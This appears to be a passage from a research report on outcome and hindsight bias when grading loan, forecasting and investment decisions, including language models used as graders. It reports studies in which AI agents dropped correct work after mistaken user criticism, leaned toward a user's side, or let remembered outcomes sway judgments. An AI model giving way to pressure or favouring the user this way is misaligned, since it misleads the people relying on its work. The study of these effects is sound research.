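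The list of options is incomplete because the officer never considered waiting until September, when the customer decides whether to renew. If the customer renews, the PD is 2% and the loan is worth 2.9. If not, the bank refuses the loan and loses nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 0.85 × 2.9, or about 2.5, if the borrower still wants the loan by then, compared with 1.85 for approving now. Waiting is better if the borrower is more than about 75% likely to still want the loan. The grader can mark the officer down for this omission whether or not the loan was repaid.

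Once the grader has filed the label, someone else can open the repayment record and score the 3% with a proper scoring rule.

Without decision journals, a bank has to reconstruct its reasons for lending from the files. Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016), in *Superforecasting*, describe a review that scored a bank's bad loans on several factors and analyzed which ones best explained the size of the losses. The review found that the large losses involved clients who were in poor financial health or had no prior relationship with the bank, and the bank was able to make targeted improvements. But anyone who scores a loan after it has failed may judge its weak points too harshly, and bad loans alone can't show how many good borrowers had the same weaknesses. Journal entries for all loans would provide scores made before the outcomes were known.

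### Restoring what people thought beforehand

The psychological experiments closest to decision journals tried to restore people's earlier point of view. Davies (1987), in *Reduction of hindsight bias by restoration of foresight perspective*, studied two strategies, one used when people first encode their judgment and one when they look back. The chapter *Hindsight Bias* in the 1994 book *Behavioral Decision Theory* reports that remembering a forecast can reduce the bias. Asking people for a reason when they make the forecast helps by strengthening the memory, and asking for one when they recall it also helps. With a journal, people write down their reasons at the start and can reread them later instead of relying on memory.

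In a 1988 experiment by Hal Arkes and colleagues, neuropsychologists who already knew the correct diagnosis stated the probability they would have given it beforehand. Some first had to explain how each of the other diagnoses might have been correct. Arkes, quoted by Ness Labs, says this reduced hindsight bias by 71%. If the same reduction applied to the 3% loan, a reviewer whose estimate would have risen to 5.8% after a default would say about 3.8%, and would still consider the approval profitable. However, the neuropsychologists were estimating their own probabilities, not grading a colleague, and in the study by Brazel and colleagues, a written explanation in the audit file did not improve the evaluation of the unlucky staff auditor.

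Bui's experiments with AI agents suggest that a journal entry must be written before feedback arrives to be useful. Before reading a user's reply, an agent recorded its main claims, the evidence for each, its confidence and the options it had rejected. In one test, users wrongly criticized code that worked. Five Gemini models abandoned correct work in 9% to 28% of cases without the record, and in at most 0.23% with it. Writing the same record after reading the complaint produced very little of this improvement.

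A lender who interviews the officer only after a default is in a similar position to those agents. The comparison is loose, because a default may be evidence about the loan, whereas a mistaken complaint is no evidence about the work. The record also helped better models less on some tasks. In a test with 20 reports, it cut one model's false reversals from 93% to 7%, but Gemini 4.0 Argon's rate was 0% without it and 7% with it.

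### Hindsight bias among investment bankers

A trader who misremembers old forecasts will also underestimate risk. Suppose the trader expected a return of $m$, the return turned out to be $x$, and the trader now remembers having expected

$$m'=m+\lambda(x-m),$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the hindsight bias. The remembered surprise $x-m'$ is then only $1-\lambda$ times the real one. With $\lambda$ at 0.25, a trader in a market with a true volatility of 18% would estimate it at 13.5%. A journal that records $m$ prevents this mistake.

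In *Hindsight bias, risk perception and investment performance*, Biais and Weber (2008) derived the same tendency from a theoretical model and found it in an experiment with 67 students in Mannheim. They also measured hindsight bias in 85 investment bankers in London and Frankfurt and found that the more biased bankers performed worse. The association held after they controlled for overconfidence and experience. They did not try to reduce the bias, so the study doesn't show that doing so would have improved anyone's results. Some other trait could have made the same bankers both less biased and more successful.

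### Answering for the process

A bank that grades journal entries is using process accountability, in which people must justify how they reached a decision. Under outcome accountability, they answer only for the result. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews the laboratory research, which mostly favors process accountability. In an influential study by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), people estimated probabilities about other people's attitudes, and those accountable for their process were better calibrated. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player, because it adds pressure but no guidance. Another experiment found that process accountability made people less inclined to keep investing in a failing project, which is a familiar problem for lenders with troubled borrowers.

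Patil and colleagues doubt that these results carry over to companies. The participants usually didn't know what their evaluators considered a good process, so their safest approach was to think broadly and prepare for any question. Employees normally know what their managers want and can simply supply it. The experimenters may also have treated the two groups differently in other ways. People accountable for process often expected an interview about their thinking, which may have made them feel respected, while some of those accountable for outcomes just received a bonus for good results.

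The benefit also depends on the task. In three studies, *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) found that process accountability improved judgment in simple tasks but not in complex ones, where the meaning of one cue depends on the others. Credit decisions are often complex in this way, since heavy debt may be harmless for a company with steady income and dangerous for one without. A later paper reports its null result in its title, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*.

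### A ten-month forecasting tournament

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, compared the systems over a much longer period. They randomly assigned 1,850 people to be accountable for process, outcomes or both in a tournament with 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Everyone first took the same 90-minute forecasting course.

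Forecasters accountable for outcomes received Brier scores. Those accountable for process received a monthly score out of 100. Half of it was based on behavior that had predicted accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. For the other half, about 11 trained raters scored each written justification without seeing the writer's name or probability. The questions were still open, and the raters were using the justifications to update their own forecasts, so this half of the score was an outcome-blind label. A third group received both scores, weighted equally.

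The table shows the accuracy of each group's average forecast, measured on a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. It also shows how often reading a justification led a rater to change a forecast.

| Accountable for | Brier score | Readings that changed a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Process and outcomes | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Outcomes | 0.277 | 8.2% |

A bank that graded these forecasters by how persuasive their reasons were would have ranked the groups in exactly the wrong order. But the reasons were not misleading. Raters who changed their forecasts became more accurate 85% of the time, and they improved by about the same amount whichever group had written the reasons.

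The advantage of outcome accountability was larger on questions that came later in the season, as one would expect if people were learning from results. The advantage was less clear for individuals than for group averages. Individual forecasters accountable for outcomes beat those accountable for process by 0.018 on the Brier score, but the gap was not significant overall on a different measure of error. About 80% of the process group stayed to the end, compared with about 85% of the outcome group.

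The groups in the experiment differed in feedback as well as incentives. Forecasters in the process group learned how the questions had turned out but did not receive a detailed breakdown of their Brier scores until the season was over, so less useful feedback may explain some of the difference. The outcome group was judged by a proper scoring rule over many questions, not by raw results.

### Loan officers paid for results

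Cole, Kanz and Klapper, in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, tested accountability for outcomes on professional lenders. They had 206 loan officers from Indian banks evaluate real applications for small business loans that a lender had already processed. The officers saw what the lender had known at the time but nothing about repayment. The six files in each session were four performing loans, one defaulted loan and one application the lender had declined.

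Under the baseline scheme, an officer earned 20 rupees for approving a loan that performed, nothing for approving one that defaulted, and 10 for declining a loan. An officer who cared only about this money would approve any loan with a probability of default below 50%. A second scheme penalized defaults, and a third paid for every approval regardless of the result.

Compared with the baseline, officers facing a penalty were 11 percentage points less likely to approve the loans that had defaulted, while their overall approval rate fell only slightly. Profit per approved loan rose by between \$149 and \$176, or about 3% of the median loan. Officers paid for volume had an approval rate about 8 percentage points higher than the baseline, and profit per loan fell by up to 5% of the median loan. Outcome-based pay can therefore improve decisions even though luck affects each payment, because officers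 who don't yet know the outcome respond to what they can expect to earn.

Delaying payment weakened the effect. In some sessions, officers had to pay to read further sections of a file. Officers under the penalty scheme bought about 1.7 more sections when paid immediately than when paid 90 days later. Real loans take much longer than 90 days to resolve, whereas a bank can grade a journal entry within a week. This speed may be the strongest practical argument for process accountability in lending, though Cole and colleagues did not test paying officers for their reasoning.

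### Entries written for the grader

Cole and colleagues also asked officers to rate each applicant from 0 to 100 on 15 criteria. More than 100 officers rated each loan, and the researchers used the average as their measure of risk because a loan's realized outcome may be a poor guide to how risky it looked beforehand. Loans that later defaulted had received significantly lower ratings, so these outcome-blind labels were informative. Hiding the outcome kept luck out of the ratings, but the officers' incentives still affected them. When officers were paid for volume, they rated the same loans up to 0.16 standard deviations higher, although the ratings did not affect their pay and the staff running the sessions never reviewed them.

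Officers have more reason to embellish a journal entry when it determines their grade. Suppose an officer on commission believes a borrower's PD is 6% but writes 4.5% to get below the cutoff. Scoring the forecasts would hardly deter this. The expected Brier penalty is 0.015², or about 0.0002 per loan, and by the formula used earlier for comparing two forecasters, the bank would need about 4,000 independent loans to distinguish the false figure from the officer's real estimate. The bank would detect the understatement sooner by having colleagues without a commission read a random sample of the same files and state their own PDs.

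Honest entries can also be used against the people who wrote them. Suppose the customer in the example leaves and the borrower defaults. A reviewer who knows this may read the line about September as a warning that the officer ignored, although the entry's figures put the chance of both events at only 0.15 × 9%, or 1.35%. If the officer had left the line out, the same reviewer could have called the entry careless. Officers who expect such reviews will learn to mention fewer risks, which makes the journal less useful. The bank therefore still has to withhold the outcome from whoever grades the entry.

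Grading the process can also encourage conformity. *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, 2017) cites critics who warn that employees can follow accepted practice as a ritual and then use it as an excuse when things go wrong. If the grading guide asks for three years of accounts, an officer may refuse a sound borrower who has only one year of accounts but a signed contract with a reliable customer. The paper treats such conformity as one of two opposite errors, the other being to stray too far from the rules.

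Combining the two kinds of accountability may limit both errors. In the forecasting tournament, individuals who received both scores were about as accurate as those judged only on outcomes, and their justifications were nearly as persuasive as those of the process group. A bank could combine blind grades for journal entries with Brier scores for the recorded PDs. But the forecasters received new results about three times a month, while an officer who makes five-year loans would work for years with little feedback except the process grades.

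## Language models as graders: outcomes shown and outcomes remembered

A bank that wants to grade thousands of journal entries soon after officers write them will probably use a language model for some of the work. The model can learn the result of a decision from the prompt, if the file mentions that the borrower defaulted, or from its training data, if that data includes text written after the event. Deleting the mention from the file does not remove what the model learned in training.

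No published study appears to have measured outcome bias in language models that grade financial decisions. Researchers have tested model graders for many other biases, and *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists several, such as preferring an answer because of its position and giving weight to fake references. The evidence on outcomes comes from software tasks, legal stories and medical cases.

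### Lessons written after bad luck

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) studied AI agents that write lessons from past runs and read them before later ones. In each of 256 synthetic tasks, such as exporting sales records, an agent could use either of two tools. A log showed that one tool had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. In a scripted previous run, the agent had used one of the tools, and the experimenter had set the result to either a success or a temporary failure. A model wrote a lesson from that run. A new session of the same model then read the log, the previous result and one memory note, and named the tool it would use next.

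One more failure should hardly affect the choice between the two tools. In a sample task, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240. Another failure lowers the better tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, still far above the other's 60.4%.

Eleven models gave 90,084 answers. The table shows how often they chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one.

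| Memory note | Chose the worse tool |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant fact | 0.4% |
| Lesson written from a success | 0.4% |
| Lesson written from the failure | 11.6% |
| Lesson from the failure, written with a note on decision quality | 7.5% |
| Lesson from the failure, written under a neutral instruction | 3.1% |

The report of the failure had little effect by itself, since models that read it with an irrelevant fact almost always stayed with the better tool. The lesson mattered only alongside that report. When the same lesson followed a success, models chose the worse tool in 0.2% of cases. The experiment doesn't show whether the lesson's advice or reading about the failure twice changed the choice.

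The instruction's wording may have contributed. Nakayashiki used instructions from ReasoningBank, a published memory system with separate ones for successes and failures. After a failure, the model must explain why the run failed and how to prevent it, which implies that somebody made a mistake. A bank form with the question "What went wrong with this loan?" has the same flaw.

Good luck had almost no effect on the models' choices. After the worse tool succeeded by luck, models chose it again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% of the time with an irrelevant fact. But in the follow-up to Pollmann and colleagues' experiment, good luck shifted people's ratings more than bad luck did.

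Nakayashiki tested two remedies. The first was a three-sentence note telling the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand, not to treat one outcome as evidence, and to recommend a change only if the decision was unsound. It removed about 37% of the increase over the irrelevant fact. The second was the neutral instruction, which was the same after successes and failures and invited the model to say if nothing needed to change. It removed about 76%, though we can't tell which of these two features helped.

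The models behind these averages differ widely. The next table covers the six models on which the lessons had a clear effect, again in cases where the better tool had failed by chance.

| Model | Lesson | Lesson with quality note | Lesson under neutral instruction | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
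| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in these comparisons, and two smaller models from the same companies showed effects of 3 to 5 percentage points. Neither remedy clearly helped Mistral Large 4. A bank would therefore have to test a remedy on the model it plans to use.

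Reading the lessons would not have reliably revealed the problem. None of Grok 4.7's lessons from these failures named the worse tool, yet they led the model to choose it. Two-thirds of Claude Opus 5.5's lessons named it, but they had no effect on that model's choice.

Some of the effect may have been reasonable. The lessons raised the error rate by about 4 percentage points in the half of the tasks where the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, and by about 18 points in the half where it didn't. Without that statement, a model could treat a recent failure as evidence that the tool had broken, just as a lender could treat a default as evidence that a 3% estimate was too low.

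These models chose tools and did not grade anybody, so the 11.6% does not estimate outcome bias in credit review. The failures also carried no information about the tools' reliability, but a default may reveal an ignored warning, and the same remedies might stop a model from learning from it. The closest financial case would be a model that reviews loans while keeping notes on past defaults.

### Hindsight in legal and clinical judgments

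In earlier research, models made judgments more like grades. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) repeated two of Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Llama 2 and Gemini Pro. In one, each model estimated the risk of harm in a story, learned whether the story ended harmlessly or badly, and then judged the risk again, along with the person's negligence, blame and deserved punishment.

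For GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, the ending shifted every judgment, by 1.43 to 5.97 standard deviations. The largest effect in people was 0.83. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because repeated answers from one model vary less than answers from different people. The average standard deviation was 0.88 for the models and 1.62 for people. After a rough adjustment for this, the smallest effect in these models is about the size of the largest in people. For Gemini Pro, only the probability judgments shifted, but it gave 28 usable answers in 100 attempts.

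When the models read both endings, the ending no longer made a significant difference to GPT-4's or Gemini Pro's judgments of risk, recklessness and negligence, though GPT-4 still assigned more blame and punishment after the bad ending. For Claude 2.1, the ending's effect on blame grew from 4.47 to 6.37 standard deviations. These models are now three years old, so their results are a poor guide to the models a bank would use today.

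*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on management decisions. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias, the average score for hindsight bias was 0.33. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.17 and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.53, the highest of any model, so the results for one model may not apply even to others from the same company. The 30 biases tested did not include outcome bias.

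Two studies of medical cases suggest how a full record could distort a grade. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) gave AI systems complete hospital records and asked for the decision at an earlier point in the case. Some answers relied on evidence that didn't exist yet. The study counted only explicit reliance, so the true amount may be higher.

*From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) compared how well ten models chose evidence for a diagnosis. With three steps of evidence, they reached the correct diagnosis in 33.1% of cases when they chose without knowing what they would find, and in 73.5% when they could see the whole case except the diagnosis. This difference reflects ability rather than bias, but it suggests that a model with a borrower's full history could easily identify the question that mattered, and then mark down an officer who had no obvious reason to ask it.

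### Asking a copy that has not seen the result

Research on other kinds of information suggests that the simplest remedy for an outcome already in the prompt, telling the model to ignore it, is unreliable. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that earlier scores in the prompt influenced model graders, and in the case where it tested remedies, neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the effect. *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026), an audit of a system that monitors cryptocurrency transactions, cites similar findings as the reason for changing the system's structure instead of its prompts.

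*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compared such instructions with actually withholding the information. Two older models made 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. The table shows, in log-odds, how far each model's answers were from the ones it gave without those details. A shift of 1.34 log-odds raises a 50% chance of "yes" to 79%.

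| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Use only a redacted version in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The instructions reduced some of the models' average preferences for particular groups, but they moved individual answers further from the blind answers. Asking a model to answer as if it didn't know worked worst. Fischhoff's participants had also failed when asked to do this.

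The successful remedy sent the redacted case to a fresh copy of the model and returned the copy's answer to the original. Both of the models tested usually adopted that answer. Their final answers were closer to the blind ones than with no remedy, and no longer significantly favored any group.

In another experiment, the models judged disputes between the user and someone else, and could see the verdict of a copy that didn't know which side was the user's. Qwen adopted the copy's verdict in 85% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 79%. Both did so more often when the verdict favored the user. A model that has seen a default might likewise overrule a favorable blind grade, so a bank should record the blind copy's grade as the label and never pass it back to the model that saw the outcome.

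The bank should also have separate software or a person prepare the redacted file. When Christian and Mazor let models decide whether to consult a copy of themselves about the cases involving race and gender, they did so at most 35% of the time and often left gendered pronouns in the text. In a loan file, a phrase such as "the written-off balance" would similarly reveal the outcome.

Christian and Mazor did not test outcomes. Their method also can't remove anything the model learned in training, such as the fact that a company collapsed in 2023, because the copy had the same training.

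### Remembering what happened next

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) traces look-ahead leakage to training text, which often contains both a news story and later articles about the market's reaction. A model can therefore learn that a company announced a loan and that its shares then jumped. When the model grades someone who bought the shares just before the announcement, it may credit the buyer with foresight.

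Training data rarely covers an individual small business loan, but it does cover the state of the economy. Suppose a model grades a restaurant loan that an officer approved in December 2019 at a 3% probability of default. If what the model learned about the pandemic in training leads it to use 8% instead, an approval that was profitable at 3% will look like a losing one.

In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) developed an audit for this kind of memory and applied it to 15 models from seven developers. Each model read US economic data for a given month, as published at the time, and wrote eight market hypotheses, each predicting a direction. Jia then subtracted the share of pessimistic predictions in 36 calm months from the share in 11 crisis months, such as those after September 2008. If a model relied only on the data, adding the date should hardly change this gap.

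Adding the date widened the gap in all six models from 2026, by 14 to 33 percentage points, and in four of the five from 2025, by 17 to 42 points. The three models from 2024 with usable results showed no significant change. Jia also attached dates that were five and a half years off. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap was 49.5 points larger when Jia sorted its answers by the false dates than by the true ones, so its predictions followed its memory of the falsely dated period more than the data it was given.

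The audit also measures the date at which each model's memory of market outcomes ends. Jia gave each model only a date, asked repeatedly what the market had done next, and set the cutoff at the last month in which a measure of recall was above 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Twelve models recalled outcomes better than chance, and their cutoffs ranged from December 2023 to October 2025. Developers had published cutoffs for seven of the twelve. The measured cutoff was three to eight months earlier than the published one for five of these models, the same for one, and a month later for one. For GPT-5.5, Jia measured a cutoff of June 2025, while OpenAI's published cutoff was December 2025.

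Jia's models wrote hypotheses rather than grading decisions, so the audit shows that the memory affects financial judgments but not how much it would change a grade. The results also depend on how the model runs. One Qwen model showed a date effect of 19.3 points at one numerical precision and 5.6 at another, so a bank should audit the exact configuration it will use for grading. A full audit of a mid-priced model cost Jia between \$19 and \$30.

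### Why removing names is not enough

A lender cannot rely on deleting company names and dates to prevent look-ahead. Jia cites research by Glasserman and Lin, who found that the advantage from look-ahead remained after company names were removed. A model can also identify the period from the remaining figures alone. Given economic data without the date, GPT-5.5 named the correct year for every month before its cutoff, and Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek v4-flash did so for 95% of months. Qwen3.6-27B named the correct year for only 9%, yet its predictions still changed when Jia added the date.

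Other details can matter more than the date itself. For GPT-5.4-mini, 57% of the total effect came from background information that accompanied the date. In a loan file, the interest rate or a reference to a new regulation could have the same effect. Masking removes such cues, but the model retains the knowledge, and a detail the bank overlooked could lead the model to use it.

Telling the model to use only information from before a certain date is also unreliable. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) tested models on simpler chronological tasks and concluded from the results that such instructions were unlikely to work well, although models with extended reasoning did much better on the tasks. Some researchers instead train models only on text from before a chosen date, so the models never learn what happened later.

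### A working rule for each route

The prompt should not reveal the outcome anywhere, including in notes from earlier cases or in fields updated after the decision. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), an audit of forecasts about clinical trials, warns that a field that looks like part of a trial's original design may date from after the result. The trial registry keeps every version of each record, so researchers can check what the field contained at registration. A bank also needs dated versions of its loan files, because a credit score refreshed in 2021 could reveal a default on a loan from 2019.

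To limit recall of outcomes, a model should grade only decisions made after its measured cutoff, with web search turned off. If the developer's published cutoff is later, that date is safer, because recall below Jia's threshold may not be zero. Jia's results support this rule because, after the cutoff, adding a date changed the share of pessimistic predictions by no more than about 7 percentage points in any model tested.

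This rule limits how soon a bank can check the grades. If a model's cutoff is October 2025, the first one-year loans it can grade have only just finished, and the first five-year loans will run until late 2030. An older model such as Llama 3.1 70B, with a measured cutoff of December 2023, could also grade loans from 2024 and 2025, though probably less skillfully.

The bank should then test whether outcomes still affect the grades. To test the prompt, it can run the paired-outcome test described earlier, with the model as the grader. To test the model's memory, which can't be randomly assigned, the bank can vary the date on a loan file. It could give the model the same file dated spring 2007 and spring 2013, with identical economic figures. If the 2007 version gets lower grades on average, the model's memory of the financial crisis is probably affecting them.

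## Grading investment rationales before returns exist

Investment returns may take years to arrive. Until then, the value of a rationale grade depends on the criteria and how consistently graders apply them.

### Criteria and score levels

A grader can use the decision file to check whether an investment memo's facts are supported, whether it names the main risks, whether the position size fits the argument, and whether the analyst considered alternatives. The scoring guides in *ICBCBench* are more detailed, with 4 to 6 main criteria and 12 to 16 subcriteria. At least three further experts reviewed each guide.

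Each score level needs a description that two graders would read the same way. A grader can't tell from "Considers risk well" whether to give a memo a 3 or a 4. The table describes levels 1, 3 and 5, and graders can use 2 and 4 for memos that fall in between.

| Criterion | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | A key figure contradicts the file | All figures match the file, but the memo omits a fact that weakens the argument | All figures match, and the memo discusses the facts that weaken the argument |
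| Risks | No specific risk | A specific risk and its effect on the price, but another major risk is missing | Every major risk in the file, with its effect on the price |
| Position size | Breaks one of the fund's limits | Within the limits, but unexplained | Within the limits, with the loss in the bad case worked out |
| Alternatives | None | One, without a comparison | At least two, including not investing, compared on gain and loss |

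### Grading a short trade memo

Suppose an analyst writes this memo about Norvale, an invented pump maker:

> We recommend buying Norvale at 40 and putting 6% of the fund into it. Orders rose 18% last year, and the shares cost 10 times earnings, compared with 14 for competitors. We expect a price of 52 within a year. The main risk is that oil companies cut their orders, which could take the price to 28.

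The decision file confirms these figures, but it also shows that 11 of the 18 points of growth came from buying another company and that Norvale must repay a large loan in nine months. The fund's rules forbid any position that would lose more than 1.5% of the fund's value in the analyst's own bad case.

| Criterion | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 3 | The figures are right, but the memo omits the source of most of the growth |
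| Risks | 3 | The memo covers the oil orders but misses the loan |
| Position size | 1 | A fall from 40 to 28 is 30%, which would cost the fund 1.8% |
| Alternatives | 1 | The memo mentions none |

The average score is 2, and it stays at 2 even if the price reaches 52. The analyst can also use the scores to see what to fix. For example, cutting the position to 5% of the fund would bring the loss down to the limit.

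These criteria don't cover the memo's failure to give probabilities for the good and bad cases. The two prices are equally far from 40, so the trade makes money on average only if the good case is more likely. The fund could add a criterion for probabilities, but only for memos it has not yet graded.

### Checking that graders agree

Before using the scores as labels, the fund should have two graders score a sample of memos independently. A common measure of their agreement is the quadratic-weighted kappa,

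$$\kappa_w=1-\frac{D_{\text{same}}}{D_{\text{all}}},$$

where $D_{\text{same}}$ is the average squared difference between their scores for the same memo, and $D_{\text{all}}$ is the average when every score from one grader is compared with every score from the other. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. If $D_{\text{same}}$ is 0.5 and $D_{\text{all}}$ is 2, kappa is 0.75. The sample should include weak memos as well as strong ones, because when all memos are about equally good, $D_{\text{all}}$ is small and kappa can be low even if the graders rarely differ by more than a point.

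Model graders do much better with written criteria. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of models on financial tasks, the correlation between a model's grades and experts' grades rose from 0.204 to 0.627 when the model received the scoring guide. Human graders using the guide still did better, with a correlation of 0.965 with the lead expert. Graders also seem to score reasoning more consistently than results. In *FinTrace* (2026), human graders agreed less about the quality of the final answer than about the process that led to it.

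*Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025) reports kappas of 0.64 to 0.84 for agreement among the three professionals who reviewed a model's outputs. It presents these figures as evidence that the model can replicate expert audits, but they don't show how often the professionals agreed with the model.

*FinResearchBench II* (2026) keeps a criterion only if three model judges apply it unanimously. In its validation test, the majority verdicts of models and human experts matched on 90.4% of items, and on 98.7% of the items where both groups were unanimous. This filter makes labels more consistent, but it probably favors criteria that are easy to check. For example, "Does the memo state a target price?" would pass more easily than "Is the target price plausible?"

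### ValueBlindBench

In *ValueBlindBench*, Chang and colleagues tested whether model judges grade investment rationales reliably enough to justify reporting the results. Four language models made cryptocurrency trading decisions. For each decision, a model received 60 one-minute price records, its current portfolio and its limits, then chose its trades and explained them. The models wrote 1,000 explanations across five market periods.

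Three of the four models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also the judges and scored every explanation from 1 to 5 on six criteria. Chang and colleagues set the agreement rules in advance. If the average kappa between pairs of judges was at least 0.4, they could report a ranking. Between 0.2 and 0.4 they could report only a problem with the method, and below 0.2 they had to stop.

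| Criterion | Average kappa |
|---|---|
| Action coherence | 0.94 |
| Risk alignment | 0.88 |
| Uncertainty handling | 0.79 |
| Position sizing | 0.76 |
| Information use | 0.60 |
| Constraint awareness | 0.20 |

Kappa for the overall score was 0.72, well above the gate. Without separate gates for each criterion, this figure would have hidden the near-total failure on constraint awareness, which covers limits on cash, exposure and borrowing.

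Every judge ranked Claude's explanations first, so its lead did not depend on Claude grading itself. The other three models' averages were within 0.03 points of each other, and their order changed when Chang and colleagues removed Claude from the panel. Under their rules, that change required a fourth judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its scores for Qwen3 and Gemini did not differ significantly, so they reported a tie for second place.

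A single judge would have made the results look more precise than they were. The panel found significant differences in 20 of 36 comparisons between models on particular criteria. Claude as the only judge would have found 27, including nine that the panel did not confirm.

### Short explanations and vague score levels

Chang and colleagues also ran two stress tests, each with 50 specially written explanations. Long, confident explanations with wrong reasoning averaged 1.44, compared with 4.35 for the ordinary ones, so the judges were not rewarding length or confidence alone. But the judges barely distinguished these wrong explanations from correct ones of at most 60 words, which averaged only 1.54 even though they cited at least three features of the data and did not hedge.

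Chang and colleagues conclude that the judges severely penalize explanations below about 60 words, but their other results make it unlikely that length alone explains the test explanations' low scores. Gemini wrote fewer than 60 words in 84% of its ordinary explanations and GPT-5.5 in only 3%, yet their average scores were almost the same. Given the published averages, Gemini's short explanations must have scored at least 3.9 on average. The test explanations' lack of hedging may also have lowered their scores, since one criterion was the handling of uncertainty.

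Graders can miss analysis that an analyst did but left out of the memo. Norvale's analyst may have compared three competitors without writing it down, but would get a 1 for alternatives regardless. A fund can reduce this problem by giving analysts a form with a space for each criterion.

The scoring levels for constraint awareness were vague, so Chang and colleagues rewrote them to require explicit arithmetic on cash, position and borrowing for a 5. When GPT-5.5 regraded 120 explanations, the average score fell by 0.42 points and Qwen3 replaced Claude in first place on this criterion. Claude's earlier lead apparently came partly from explanations that discussed the limits without checking the numbers. Only one judge did the regrading, so we don't know whether the new wording improved agreement between judges.

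The study doesn't compare the model judges with human experts. Chang and colleagues argue that experts can't know which trades will succeed either, and may also prefer polished memos. This is a good reason not to treat experts' grades as the truth, but experts could have said whether the short explanations were adequate. A fund that wants model judges to take over some of its investment committee's work also needs to know how often the judges and experts disagree.

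### Checking the reasoning behind stock picks

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), researchers at Spain's securities regulator, assessed reasoning separately from returns in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*. Each month from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 shares in Spain's main index.

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk found 22 types of error. One model used the accounts of Amadeus Fire, a different company, for Amadeus IT Group. Others treated a low price relative to earnings as a bad sign, reported a weighted score of 0.71 when the correct figure was 0.56, or gave every bank the same default score. The explanations still sounded coherent, which the researchers call a "fluency trap". A grader with the decision file could catch most of these errors, but one who read only the explanation might not. The researchers did not report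 how often each error occurred, so we can't tell from the study which model reasons best or which errors are the most costly.

They then measured the returns of a portfolio that bought each model's five highest-scoring shares and bet against its five lowest.

| Instructions to the model | Average monthly return above the index | Shares classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| A simple question | 0.35% | 55.4% |
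| Six specified factors | 2.24% | 57.9% |
| Six factors, with a person correcting errors | 3.04% | 57.1% |

The pattern fits the idea that better reasoning leads to better picks, but the support for the last step is weak. Each model's monthly results had a standard deviation of at least 3 percentage points, so a gap of 0.8 points over ten months could easily be luck. The share of correct classifications also fell slightly. The corrections relied only on earlier information, but they could continue after the first trading day of the month, so the person making them could have known how the month had started.

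### What sways a model judge

Recent audits suggest that the effect of length depends on which model is judging. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found that GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, while five models from 2026 penalized it even when it appeared in the better answer. A fund therefore can't assume that a memo's length has no effect on its grade, even though a longer memo won't reliably get a higher one. Emotional tone and invented citations also changed the 2026 models' verdicts.

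Position matters only when a judge compares two memos, so grading each memo separately avoids the problem. In the same audit, swapping the order of two answers changed 37 in 100 verdicts beyond chance for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but at most 6 for the 2026 models. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) still found that MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts after a swap.

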